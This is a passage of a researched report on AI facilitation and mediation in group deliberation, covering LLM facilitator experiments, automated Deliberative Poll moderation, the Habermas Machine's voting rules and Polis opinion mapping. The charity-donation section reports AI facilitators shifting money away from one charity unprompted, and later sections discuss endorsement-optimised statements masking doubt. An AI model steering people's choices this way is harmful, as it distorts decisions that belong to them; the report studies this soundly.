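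The measure of success also combines accuracy with unanimity. A group that voted two for A and one for C counted as a failure, just like a group that unanimously chose C. AI facilitation more than quadrupled the odds of a unanimous vote, so some of the gain may have come from more groups reaching agreement, rather than from more people recognising the best candidate. More agreement would matter to a jury that needs a unanimous verdict, but less to a town that decides by majority vote.

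The transcripts partly explain how the AI helped. Groups without a facilitator mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private ratings for candidate A. Groups with the shared facilitator mentioned 2.3 and made about a third fewer vague remarks, such as that a candidate had many exceptional qualities. The researchers had predicted more sharing and used a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. The ordinary two-tailed test would double the p-value from 0.014 to 0.028, still below the usual limit of 0.05.

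Groups with private assistants mentioned 1.9 of these ratings, not detectably more than groups without AI, but succeeded as often as groups with the shared facilitator. Greater disclosure therefore cannot be the whole explanation. After adjusting for the amount of discussion, groups with private assistants repeated public ratings about half as often as groups without AI. Members in both AI conditions also sent about 60 per cent more messages agreeing on a candidate, which is surprising for a system designed partly to slow agreement.

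The nudges did not make participation more equal, but members of these small groups already contributed similar amounts of text, so there was little to correct. Participants rated the shared facilitator more favourably than the private assistants on seven of eight questions, and some disliked that each member received different messages. Citizens may object more strongly if an AI speaks privately to each of them before a vote.

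### More facts without better choices

An earlier and larger experiment had a less encouraging result. Alsobay and colleagues asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The researchers distributed 30 facts within each group so that every member's own facts favoured the same wrong city. Groups had ten minutes to discuss the choice by text. Some had no help, some saw a single message encouraging them to share what they knew, some had a human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

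| Facilitation | Every member added a new fact | Shared facts favoured the best city | Group chose the best city |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| One message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 63% | 23% |

GPT-4o got groups to share about three more facts than they did without help, mainly by drawing in people who would otherwise have shared none. But the differences in the last column could be due to chance. The third column shows what a group would have chosen if it had subtracted each city's bad points from its good ones. The facts shared in the GPT-4o groups favoured the best city 63 per cent of the time, but only 23 per cent of these groups chose it. They gave more weight to facts about the city they had favoured from the start.

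Several differences might explain why Córdova's facilitator improved decisions when the GPT-4o facilitator did not. Córdova's argued against early favourites and chose when to post, while GPT-4o mostly posted on a schedule. Córdova's also used a newer model and, in its shared form, had information on who held which kind of information. Córdova's task was easier too. The groups were smaller, one member began with the right answer, and the instructions explained exactly how to recognise the best candidate. Because all these differed at once, nobody can yet tell which mattered.

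### Dividing money among charities

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied a decision with no correct answer, involving 879 people and $7,200 of real donations. In each of three rounds, members of three-person groups privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and divided it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence over where the money went.

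The first study, with 204 people, compared the AI models Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. The second, with 675 people in 225 groups, compared two Gemini facilitators with no facilitation. One mainly summarised, while the other worked from a list of common failures, such as agreeing without giving reasons, and usually responded to them with questions.

Neither facilitator significantly increased consensus, which Parisi and colleagues measured by how similar the three members' divisions were. There was little room for improvement, since the median group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion.

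Yet the facilitators changed where some of the money went. Groups with the questioning facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget than groups without AI, and those with the summarising facilitator gave it 3.8 points less. Nobody had instructed the AI to favour or oppose any charity. Parisi and colleagues suggest, based on the transcripts, that the AI often repeated a division of the budget one member proposed, which could make an unusual proposal seem more important or legitimate.

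The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory because they designed the study to measure consensus. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 possible comparisons, and about one would appear significant at the usual 5% level by chance. But the result for the Global Fund for Women had a p-value below 0.001, so it would remain significant after a strict correction for 18 comparisons. The cause of the shift is less certain. Part of it may not be steering, because a question that makes people reconsider their own reasons could also change how they divide the money. A study could separate the two effects by having the AI repeat randomly chosen proposals and checking whether the group's decision follows them.

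Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many of those who did said it made the discussion more inclusive. But messages were no more evenly spread among members than without AI. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". People also sent slightly fewer messages when an AI was present, about 14 per round instead of 15. In the first study, Gemini wrote more than four times as many words as the three people combined.

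The illusion was not universal. After each round, participants rated how heard they felt, and the ratings were about the same without AI (4.5 out of 5) as with either AI facilitator (4.4). The reports of greater inclusion come from comments in which people explained why they preferred a facilitator. Some of them may have noticed a real effect that message counts miss. If a summary accurately restates a quiet member's view, the others may take it more seriously even though that member has not spoken more. Parisi and colleagues did not measure each member's influence, so their results cannot show whether this happened. They do show that organisers should not rely on satisfaction surveys to tell whether a facilitator has made participation more equal.

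### Why facilitation can help one group and steer another

The hiring and charity results are compatible because the groups faced different problems and the researchers measured different outcomes. In the hiring task, members lacked facts that others had, and about two-thirds of groups failed without help. The charity groups all had the same information and mostly agreed already, so a facilitator had few facts to uncover and little disagreement to reduce. Córdova and colleagues counted correct unanimous votes, while Parisi and colleagues measured how much closer people's preferences became.

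When an AI repeats a point, the effect can also depend on whether the point is a fact or a preference. Repeating that candidate A is exceptional at teaching helps everyone remember something relevant to choosing the right candidate. Repeating one member's suggestion to give a charity 70 per cent of the money gives that member's preference extra weight. A shift towards A is an improvement in the hiring task because A is the best candidate, but there is no similar standard for judging a shift between charities.

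A town's decision about cars usually involves both sharing facts and weighing proposals. An AI that asks a quiet delivery driver which streets lorries use may improve the discussion, while one that keeps repeating a shopkeeper's proposed compromise may steer it. Organisers could let the AI summarise facts but have it hold off on proposals until everyone has stated their own. This precaution is plausible, but neither experiment tested it. The two facilitators also differed in their models and instructions, so a better test would use the same facilitator for both kinds of decision.

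### Comparisons with human facilitators

Alsobay's experiment is one of the few to compare an LLM directly with human facilitators in live groups. GPT-4o drew out about 2.5 more facts than the human facilitators did, and participants rated it better at encouraging people to share and at summarising. It addressed someone by name in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for the humans. But its messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the humans, and participants found it more distracting. Some felt singled out or rushed. The human facilitators were ordinary online participants given the same basic instructions as the AI, so the experiment is weak evidence of how GPT-4o would compare with trained professionals.

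Smaller studies have had similar results. A conference report on snurb.info describes 40 half-hour online discussions about climate change in which moderators tried to encourage people to listen to one another. Human and AI moderation both improved listening somewhat, and AI did very slightly better.

The most extensive evidence concerns a much simpler system, an automated moderator that Stanford University researchers built for Deliberative Polls. Participants in these polls answer surveys before and after their discussions. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025. The largest event involved 7,863 participants from 32 countries.

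The system runs video discussions mostly by fixed rules. Participants join a visible queue and speak for up to 45 seconds at a time. Someone who has been silent for about three minutes receives a private prompt to speak, and everyone receives one if nobody has spoken for 20 seconds. A group can vote to move to the next topic, and the system moves it on if it runs too far over time. AI transcribes speech, flags possible abuse for human supervisors, and tracks which arguments from the briefing the group has discussed least, so that some prompts can mention them. It does not summarise the discussion or seek agreement.

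*Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* reports a November 2023 experiment in Finland that compared this system with human moderators. Grönlund and Herne randomly assigned 671 people to discuss four citizens' initiatives in person with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on the automated platform, in groups of about ten. In all three conditions, participants learned about the issues, became less polarised, and changed their opinions in the same direction. According to Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, support for legalising cannabis rose and support for removing the tax on diesel fell. The size of the changes differed slightly between conditions, but Grönlund and Herne conclude that the kind of moderation did not affect the outcomes overall. Gelauff and colleagues report that an audio-only randomised trial in Nepal mostly supports the same conclusion.

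These results are strong by the standards of the field because the Finnish trial used random assignment, real political issues and a broad sample of citizens. They support using an automated moderator in a carefully structured poll, particularly since Herne says it costs considerably less. Organisers still need people to supervise the discussions and help with technical problems.

But matching a human moderator in a Deliberative Poll is easier than it sounds, because the guidelines tell moderators to intervene as little as possible and not to give opinions, correct false statements or push for consensus. Participants in all three conditions also read the same briefing and could question experts, which may have caused much of the change in opinion regardless of who moderated. A trial in which some groups had no moderator would show how much moderation contributes. Similar opinion changes also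 do not show that the discussions were equally good, since people can reach the same view for better or worse reasons.

Stanford was also involved in the Finnish trial. An earlier abstract, Fishkin, Grönlund and colleagues' *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, lists two Stanford researchers, including Fishkin, among its contributors. A trial by researchers with no connection to the platform would add confidence in the findings, though Stanford's involvement is no reason to dismiss them. Data from large polls elsewhere cannot replace such a trial. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), for example, compares people who deliberated on the platform with people who only answered surveys, so it tests the effect of the whole event rather than of the moderator alone.

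### What the experiments have not measured

The LLM facilitators in the three main experiments worked with strangers in text chats that lasted about five to ten minutes. A citizens' assembly meets for days, and its members get to know one another and form alliances. An AI that is useful for ten minutes might become tiresome over that time, and its influence could accumulate if it repeatedly chose which points to carry forward. The Finnish discussions lasted several hours, but they used a moderator that mainly applied rules.

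None of the three experiments involved a decision that participants would have to live with. The charity groups controlled real money, but it went to other people. Residents deciding whether to ban cars from their street have more reason to argue hard, withhold inconvenient facts or try to exploit the facilitator. Someone who discovered that the AI tends to repeat specific numbers could keep proposing an extreme one. The experiments also did not compare LLMs with trained human facilitators, who might notice that a silent participant is upset rather than uninterested.

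*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a randomised experiment in Finland in spring 2026 in which about 400 university students deliberated about the use of AI in higher education. The experiment varied whether AI helped participants learn about the topic and whether it helped them bring different viewpoints together, and it measured knowledge, attitudes and trust.

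The effects of repeated use would take longer to study. Córdova and colleagues warn that groups might come to depend on a facilitator and become worse at organising themselves. Researchers could test this by giving some groups an AI facilitator for several meetings, then removing it and comparing their next discussion with that of groups that never had one.

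## AI that drafts statements of common ground

After a discussion, a group may still need a written position that its members can accept. Some human mediators meet each side privately before proposing a position, which is called caucus mediation. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, the most prominent AI mediator, uses a written version of this method in which people send their views to the AI without speaking to one another.

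Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*, and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it after Jürgen Habermas because they read him as arguing that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. They collected their data between January and August 2023 using versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, so the results come from technology far behind today's.

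### From five opinions to one statement

A group usually has five members and spends about 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private.
2. A generative model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, much smaller model, the reward model, predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
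4. An aggregation rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several winners, typically four.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks the group's choice.
6. Each member writes a private critique of that statement. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, which the members rank in the same way.
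7. Each member says whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one.

The group sees only four of the 64 candidate statements, because the AI eliminates the other 60 before anyone in the group reads them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the system infers people's preferences at this stage instead of asking for them.

The generative model learned from statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the reward model from the way they had ranked statements. For each person, the reward model gives every statement a score, r. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

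P(the person prefers A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that the person will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made.

The Schulze method then compares the statements two at a time. If one statement beats each of the others by a majority, it wins. Sometimes none does, because majorities can form a cycle. Suppose nine people prefer A to B by 7 to 2, B to C by 6 to 3, and C to A by 5 to 4. The method measures the strength of a chain of victories by the smallest winning vote in it. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 5, so A ranks above C. By the same reasoning, A ranks above B and wins.

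The researchers chose the Schulze method because a language model often writes several versions of the same statement. If only first choices counted, three versions of a popular compromise could split its supporters, and a less popular statement could win. The Schulze method prevents this as long as everyone ranks the versions next to one another.

### What the experiments found

| Experiment | Participants | Result |
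|---|---|---|
| AI against human mediators | 439 | Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time |
| Main experiments (three samples) | 1,692 | Members preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time |
| Revision with and without critiques | 245 | Groups ranked statements higher when the AI had seen the critiques |
| Reading one another's opinions, no mediator | 372 | No detectable change in agreement |
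| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | Agreement rose about as much as in the main experiments |

In the comparison with people, one member of each six-person group acted as mediator. The mediator received some training and was promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the AI's. The AI's lead was modest. After allowing for differences between groups and questions, Tessler and colleagues estimated a 57.5 per cent probability that a member would prefer the AI's statement (95 per cent confidence interval 53.5 to 61.4). The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the human mediators' 105, but members endorsed them more strongly even when the researchers controlled for length.

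A separate panel of 155 people judged the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion than the human mediators' statements. Its ratings showed no detectable difference in whether the statements summarised the group's opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The human mediators were not professionals, and neither they nor the AI could revise a draft after hearing objections, which is much of what a mediator does. The experiment therefore shows that the AI writes a somewhat better first draft than a motivated amateur, and does so in seconds rather than several minutes.

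The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60. Across the three main samples, the score rose by about eight points on average, as it would if one person switched to the larger side in every fifth discussion. In the first sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Participants reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30 per cent of rounds and not changing their view in 60 per cent.

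Reading and rating the other members' opinions did not have this effect on its own, so something about the mediation mattered, though not necessarily the AI. Views converged in a similar way in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, although the researchers looked for this only after the fact. None of the experiments included a group that discussed the question without a mediator, so they cannot show whether the Habermas Machine reduces division more than an ordinary conversation would.

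### How much weight the minority received

A statement can win wide endorsement by ignoring the few people who disagree. To check for this, the researchers used a program to convert every opinion and statement into numbers representing its meaning, then placed each one on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They worked out which mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched the statement's position. If the minority's opinions sat at 0 and the majority's at 1, a statement at 0.71 would give the minority a weight of 0.29.

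In the first round, the average weight given to the minority's views matched the minority's average share of the group, 29 per cent. After the critiques, it rose to 0.36. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement tends to appeal to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority's views.

This is encouraging, but the measure is crude. An opinion's position on the line accounts for only about 41 per cent of the variation in how people rated their own stance. A vague statement would also sit near the middle of the line, so it would appear to give the minority more weight even if it contained nothing the minority had written. Although the statements moved towards the minority, members' own views tended to move towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent.

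### The virtual citizens' assembly

For a more realistic test, a non-profit organisation that recruits for citizens' assemblies selected a group of 200 people that resembled the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023 and considered nine questions. Unlike a real assembly, they heard no expert testimony.

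On some questions, opinion shifted in the same direction across the whole assembly. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change.

These shifts could be what Habermas hoped for, with separate groups weighing similar reasons and reaching similar conclusions. They could also be the result of steering, since the same AI wrote every group's statements. The researchers tested for steering by checking whether groups whose statements leaned further towards "agree" also moved further towards "agree", and found no significant relationship (p = 0.15). This is evidence against the crudest kind of bias, but the test measures only which side of the group's middle opinion each statement fell on, so it would not detect influence through the AI's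 choice of reasons or framing. Every group in the assembly used the AI, so the researchers had no comparison group to help them tell the two explanations apart.

### The simulated election does most of the work

Ablation tests remove parts of a system one at a time to find out which ones matter. Tessler and colleagues (2026) report that the simulated election, meaning the predicted rankings and the rule that combines them, contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. The choice among the generative model's drafts mattered more than the model's writing skill.

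Tests of the system's predecessor had given similar results. Michiel Bakker and co-authors, most of whom later worked on the Habermas Machine, described it in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). People preferred its statements to those of language models that had only been given instructions more than 70 per cent of the time, and it clearly outperformed a similar system without the final ranking step. When the researchers secretly left out some group members' opinions, those members were more likely to dissent from the resulting statement. This is good evidence that the statements reflected what particular people had written and were not just agreeable prose.

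If the predicted votes matter most, so do errors in them. Tessler and colleagues compare a reward model that predicts some people's votes poorly to a confusing ballot paper. Language models may be less accurate about people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express themselves, and those people would lose influence without knowing it. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing members the predictions so that they can correct them. They also acknowledge that the 2024 system did nothing to vary the candidate statements beyond avoiding exact duplicates, and voters can choose only from those candidates.

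A general-purpose model might now be able to replace the specially trained ones. In 2024, the small Chinchilla reward model did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model working from instructions alone, but Gemini 1.5 Pro is now old too.

### How the voting rule changes the result

Suppose five residents, split three to two in their views, rate three draft statements about their town centre from 1 to 10.

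| Statement | Rating from each of the three | Rating from each of the two | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: close the centre to cars | 9 | 1 | 29 | 1 |
| B: close it at weekends only | 7 | 6 | 33 | 6 |
| C: improve the buses first | 5 | 8 | 31 | 5 |

A designer who wants the greatest overall satisfaction adds up the ratings and picks B. A designer who wants to protect the least satisfied resident picks the option whose lowest rating is highest, which is also B. But the Schulze method selects A, because three of the five residents prefer A to B and three prefer A to C. The method uses only the order of each resident's preferences, so it doesn't account for the fact that two residents strongly dislike A while everyone finds B acceptable.

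No calculation can show which result is fair. If the town wants a statement of common ground, B seems the better answer. If it is making a decision, the three could reasonably ask why two people should be able to block their first choice. Whoever selects the rule settles this question before anyone writes an opinion, and the residents may never learn that a choice was made.

The result also depends on the list of candidates. If the generative model had not produced B, choosing by total or by minimum would select C, the minority's favourite, while the Schulze method would still select A.

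Rules based on ratings depend on a 7 from one person meaning the same as a 7 from another, and they reward exaggeration. If the two residents who like C rated B at 4 instead of 6, C would win on both the total and the minimum. Tessler and colleagues give these reasons for preferring rankings, although people can sometimes manipulate rankings too. In the Habermas Machine, a resident could try to manipulate them by writing a more extreme opinion than they hold.

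In practice, the rules will often give the same result. Palomo Hernández notes in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the designers of the 2022 predecessor maintained that results would be similar whether the system maximised average agreement or the agreement of the most dissenting member. The Schulze method is most likely to give a different result from both when the others strongly dislike a narrow majority's favourite, as in the example, and people most want a mediator in such disputes.

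### Giving minorities a veto

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue that the Schulze method is unsuited to this task because it readily overrides a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. They want a guarantee for every group, whereas minorities in the experiments received extra weight only on average. They propose the proportional veto core, a standard Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Under it, a group of voters can block a statement if the share of alternatives that all its members prefer to that statement is larger than the share of voters outside the group.

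In the example, the two residents are 40 per cent of the voters, so they can block a statement if they both prefer more than 60 per cent of the alternatives to it. They both prefer B and C, two-thirds of the list, to A, so they can block A. The other three voters can block C in the same way. No group can block B, so it is the only statement left.

This calculation counts the three statements equally. Because a language model can write an almost unlimited number of statements, Chooi and colleagues weight each one by how often the model would produce it. Suppose the model writes A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. The two residents now prefer only 50 per cent of the alternatives to A, so they can no longer block it. The three prefer A to B, and A's 50 per cent weight is above their 40 per cent threshold, so they can block B. Only A now survives. The veto protects minorities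 against a bad voting rule, but the result depends on how often the model produces each statement. Chooi and colleagues accept that organisers would have to choose a model that voters broadly accept.

They also ask whether 16 candidates are enough. Their algorithm finds a statement that is close to meeting the standard. The number of candidates it needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many. They prove that no method can always do this with substantially fewer candidates. When they tested voting rules on preferences that ChatGPT simulated for invented people, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of the standard. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly tended to do well, except when they were poorly matched to the population.

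Another successor, *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), tries to serve the least satisfied person as the statement is being written, by comparing possible continuations a few words ahead. It uses questions and opinions from the Habermas Machine's published data. For each person, a language model estimates how natural the finished statement would sound coming from someone with that person's opinion, and the lowest estimate is the statement's score.

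Both projects improve on the theory of the Habermas Machine, but they evaluate statements with simulated preferences or a model's estimates instead of repeating the original experiment with new groups of people. Palomo Hernández observed in 2025 that only the design team had tested the system, so the findings about human participants still come from one group of researchers.

### From five people to a thousand

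The largest groups in the experiments had five discussants, and a human mediator can still compete with the AI at that size. For much larger groups, Tessler and colleagues propose working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each cluster, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statement at every stage, which would make the process easier to check than a single summary of a thousand opinions.

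Working in stages can also distort the result. If each stage followed its majority, a view could prevail with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, which is 216 residents out of 1,000. Seating people at random makes such an extreme case very unlikely, but a view that a fifth of the town holds could still be outvoted at nearly every table and disappear at the first stage. Nobody has tested the proposal yet.

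It also would not reduce the time citizens need. *Habermolt* (2026), which describes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, points out that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some critics think the Habermas Machine would be a mistake even if it worked perfectly. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but is skeptical of using a machine to generate consensus. He questions what kind of agreement it produces, whether it is morally inclusive, and what idea of rationality it assumes. He connects these doubts to people's ability to decide for themselves how to act.

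Palomo Hernández argues that the designers misread Habermas. For Habermas, people who deliberate must be open to reaching agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to impose their will. This does not mean that deliberation has to end in agreement, and Habermas himself called consensus "unattainable". He also held that any result must remain open to challenge, as must the procedure itself. On this view, a discussion may have succeeded if both sides end up understanding exactly why they cannot agree, even though it would be a failure by the standard of a system that aims for endorsement.

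Palomo Hernández's second objection is that participants do not deliberate. They write twice and evaluate twice, always alone, and never have to answer one another. If someone changes their mind, the cause is a text that an algorithm predicted they would accept, not a reason from another citizen. This last claim seems too strong, because the statements contain other members' reasons in condensed form. But participants cannot question those reasons or ask the people who gave them what they meant.

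His third objection is that the technical choices include hidden political ones. A language model wrote 10,000 discussion questions based on 175 examples from the researchers, who then removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. One example was whether it would be good to "further increase" taxes on corporations, which could suggest that these taxes had already risen a lot. Palomo Hernández concedes that the questions are not really part of the machine, and a town could supply its own. The voting rule and the training goal would be harder to replace, so the objection applies better to them.

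He also calls the system's idea of fairness utilitarian, because it maximises the group's satisfaction. That describes the 2022 predecessor, which combined predicted ratings, but not the Habermas Machine, which combines rankings. Both systems are open to his underlying complaint that they treat people's preferences as data to process, whereas deliberation should help people work out what they ought to want.

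Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, call the result "deliberation without citizens". They object to treating democracy's troubles as technical problems that a company can solve, particularly when the company is Google, whose power over public debate they consider part of the trouble. They would rather strengthen parties, trade unions and social movements, which organise people with shared interests and bring conflicts into the open. Improving the AI could not resolve this objection. It applies almost equally to citizens' assemblies with human facilitators, which Oleart and Palomo Hernández also criticise for treating participants as separate individuals, so anyone who values those assemblies has reason to accept only part of it.

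### The designers' reply

Tessler and colleagues (2026) define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they personally believe it. It can take the form "we agree on X but disagree about Y", which can set the agenda for a later debate or vote. People may also accept a statement as the outcome of a fair process while disagreeing with its content. The AI's drafts are proposals that people can criticise, amend or reject, and they are not meant to become binding policy.

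Defenders of the Habermas Machine respond to the charge of hidden choices by arguing that the system makes one important choice unusually visible. When a human mediator decides how far to accommodate two unhappy people out of five, nobody can inspect the reasoning. The Habermas Machine uses a separate, well-defined rule for this decision, and organisers could openly replace it, for example with one that gives minorities more influence.

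The reply rebuts the claim that such a system must suppress disagreement. It is less convincing as a defence of the system the researchers tested, which was rewarded in training for statements that members would endorse and mostly wrote in the form "we believe". A version rewarded for recording disagreement accurately might behave quite differently, but the designers have not reported testing one. A rule that can be changed openly is also of little use to residents unless somebody tells them which rule is in force and gives them a say in it. Publishing the rule would not reveal biases in the generative model or the reward model.

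Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, turns several of the criticisms into requirements for a new design. Every draft would include a line naming unresolved conflicts of values. The system would link each clause to the contributions behind it, and test a link by regenerating the clause without the linked contribution to see whether the clause changed. Participants could challenge a clause that misrepresented them, and people would have to ratify the final text. A resident who opposed the car ban could then trace what happened to that objection. Zaghouani has not yet tested the design with participants.

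The lack of contact between participants is harder to fix. Tessler and colleagues see it as an advantage because people who write in private don't have to worry about what the others will think of them. In surveys after the 2024 experiments, participants said that most of the time they felt they had influenced the outcome, and that they almost never felt pressured to adopt a view. But the researchers acknowledge that people who never meet have little chance to build trust or empathy, and that a policy may fail in practice without them. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the study's statistics but also argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. Neighbours who must live with a new traffic plan probably need those relationships more than strangers answering a survey.

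### Endorsing a statement and judging well

The 2024 study measured whether people liked a statement and whether their views came closer together. Neither measure shows whether the group became more likely to be right. Five residents who wrongly believe that a car ban would ruin the local shops could all endorse a clear, balanced statement saying so. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues warn that it may produce ill-informed statements from ill-informed opinions. They recommend using it within a larger process that includes expert evidence.

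Optimising a statement for endorsement could even make its mistakes harder to notice. Earlier experiments with writing assistants found that people often preferred an AI's version of their own opinion even though it made them sound more certain than they were. If a group statement understates doubts in the same way, the group's members may mistake good prose for a strong case. Critiques offer some protection, but only when at least one member knows enough to object.

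An experiment could measure group judgement directly with a hidden-profile task, in which each member has only some of the facts and sends the mediator an opinion based on them. Groups should choose the right option more often if the mediator's statement combines those facts. If the statement only uses wording that everyone can accept, groups might agree more without being right more often.

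## AI that summarises and maps many contributions

The Habermas Machine drafts statements for a handful of people, who each read the result. A town that invites comments from everybody may receive too many for each councillor to read. If 3,000 residents write in about the car ban and an official spends one minute on each comment, reading them takes 50 hours, and most councillors will see only the official's account of them. Software can shorten this work by mapping how people vote on one another's statements, picking out the arguments in what they say, or having an LLM write a summary directly.

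### Mapping opinions from votes

Polis is an open-source platform dating from 2012. Its developers explain the method in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021). An organiser poses a broad question and supplies some opening statements. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add their own statements but cannot reply to other people's, which makes it harder to drag a conversation off topic. Polis does not analyse the text of the statements.

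1. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0.
2. Few people vote on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who cast fewer than seven votes.
3. A technique called principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which people's votes differ most. The software uses the first two to place everyone on a flat map, where people who vote alike tend to be close together.
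4. A clustering algorithm, k-means, divides the map into groups of neighbours. The software tries every number of groups from two to five and picks the one that gives the most compact and distinct groups.

A 2015 conversation about Uber in Taiwan had 1,238 participants and 98 statements after filtering. The software found one group in favour of ride-hailing apps and one against. The first axis of its map of participants captured 22 per cent of the variation in the votes, and the second captured 6.2 per cent. The map therefore left out more than 70 per cent of the variation, so two people who appeared side by side could still disagree about a great deal.

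Polis also looks for statements that every group accepts. For each group g and statement c, it estimates the probability that a member of the group agrees:

P(g, c) = (1 + agree votes in g) / (2 + all votes in g)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted, and prevent a few early votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. The statement's consensus score is the product of these probabilities across all the groups:

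C(c) = P(g₁, c) × P(g₂, c) × …

Suppose Polis has divided a town's residents into two groups, and 98 people in the larger group and 38 in the smaller one have voted on both of these statements.

| Statement | Larger group | Smaller group | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the centre to cars | 94 agree: 95/100 = 0.95 | 3 agree: 4/40 = 0.10 | 71% | 0.095 |
| Let delivery vans in before 9 a.m. | 69 agree: 70/100 = 0.70 | 27 agree: 28/40 = 0.70 | 71% | 0.49 |

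A simple count of votes would rank the two statements about equally, but the second has five times the score. The score multiplies the groups' probabilities, so strong opposition from one group can give a statement a low score, and a small group counts as much as a large one.

This protects a minority only if the software has recognised it as a group. Suppose the smaller group contains 18 shopkeepers, of whom only 7 accept early deliveries, and 20 other residents, who all do. With two groups, the smaller group's 70 per cent hides the shopkeepers' objection. If the software made the shopkeepers a third group, the statement's score would fall to 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 0.27. The same split would have given 0.33 if the shopkeepers and the other residents had been about equally favourable. The number of groups can therefore affect which statements look like common ground.

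### Choices behind the map

The number of opinion groups Polis reports depends on the software as well as the votes. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations containing some 6.5 million votes. About three-quarters of the conversations with a recorded number of groups had two. Two is the minimum the software considers, so a public that largely agreed would probably still appear divided.

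In 42 of 112 conversations, Gelauff's recalculation from the final votes gave a different number of groups than Polis had reported, usually a larger one. Neither number is necessarily right. While a conversation is running, Polis starts each calculation from its previous result, and it adopts a new number of groups only after that number has come out best four times in a row. The result can therefore depend on the order in which votes arrive. Polis does not publish the intermediate results, and Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the published data. Residents therefore cannot check the official map, although they can draw another from the same data.

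The gaps in the table also matter. In conversations that kept admitting new statements, the median participant voted on only 15 per cent of the available statements, so most of that person's row consists of averages of other people's votes. Grossi (2026) points out in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that PCA was not designed for the kind of yes-or-no data Polis collects, and mentions "fair clustering" algorithms as an alternative because they can make fair representation an explicit goal. Organisers can get a fuller table by admitting few new statements. In conversations that did this, the median participant voted on 93 per cent of the statements, but residents had less say in what the conversation was about.

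Polis also influences which statements receive votes. It chooses the next statement at random, but gives more weight to new statements, those that separate the groups, and those that people agree with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone accepted has 121 times the weight of one that everyone rejected, if the two are otherwise equal. An idea that early participants dislike may therefore reach few of the later participants who would have supported it. According to Gelauff, a bug removed this weighting between March 2025 and July 2026, so conversations in that period did not work as the documentation describes.

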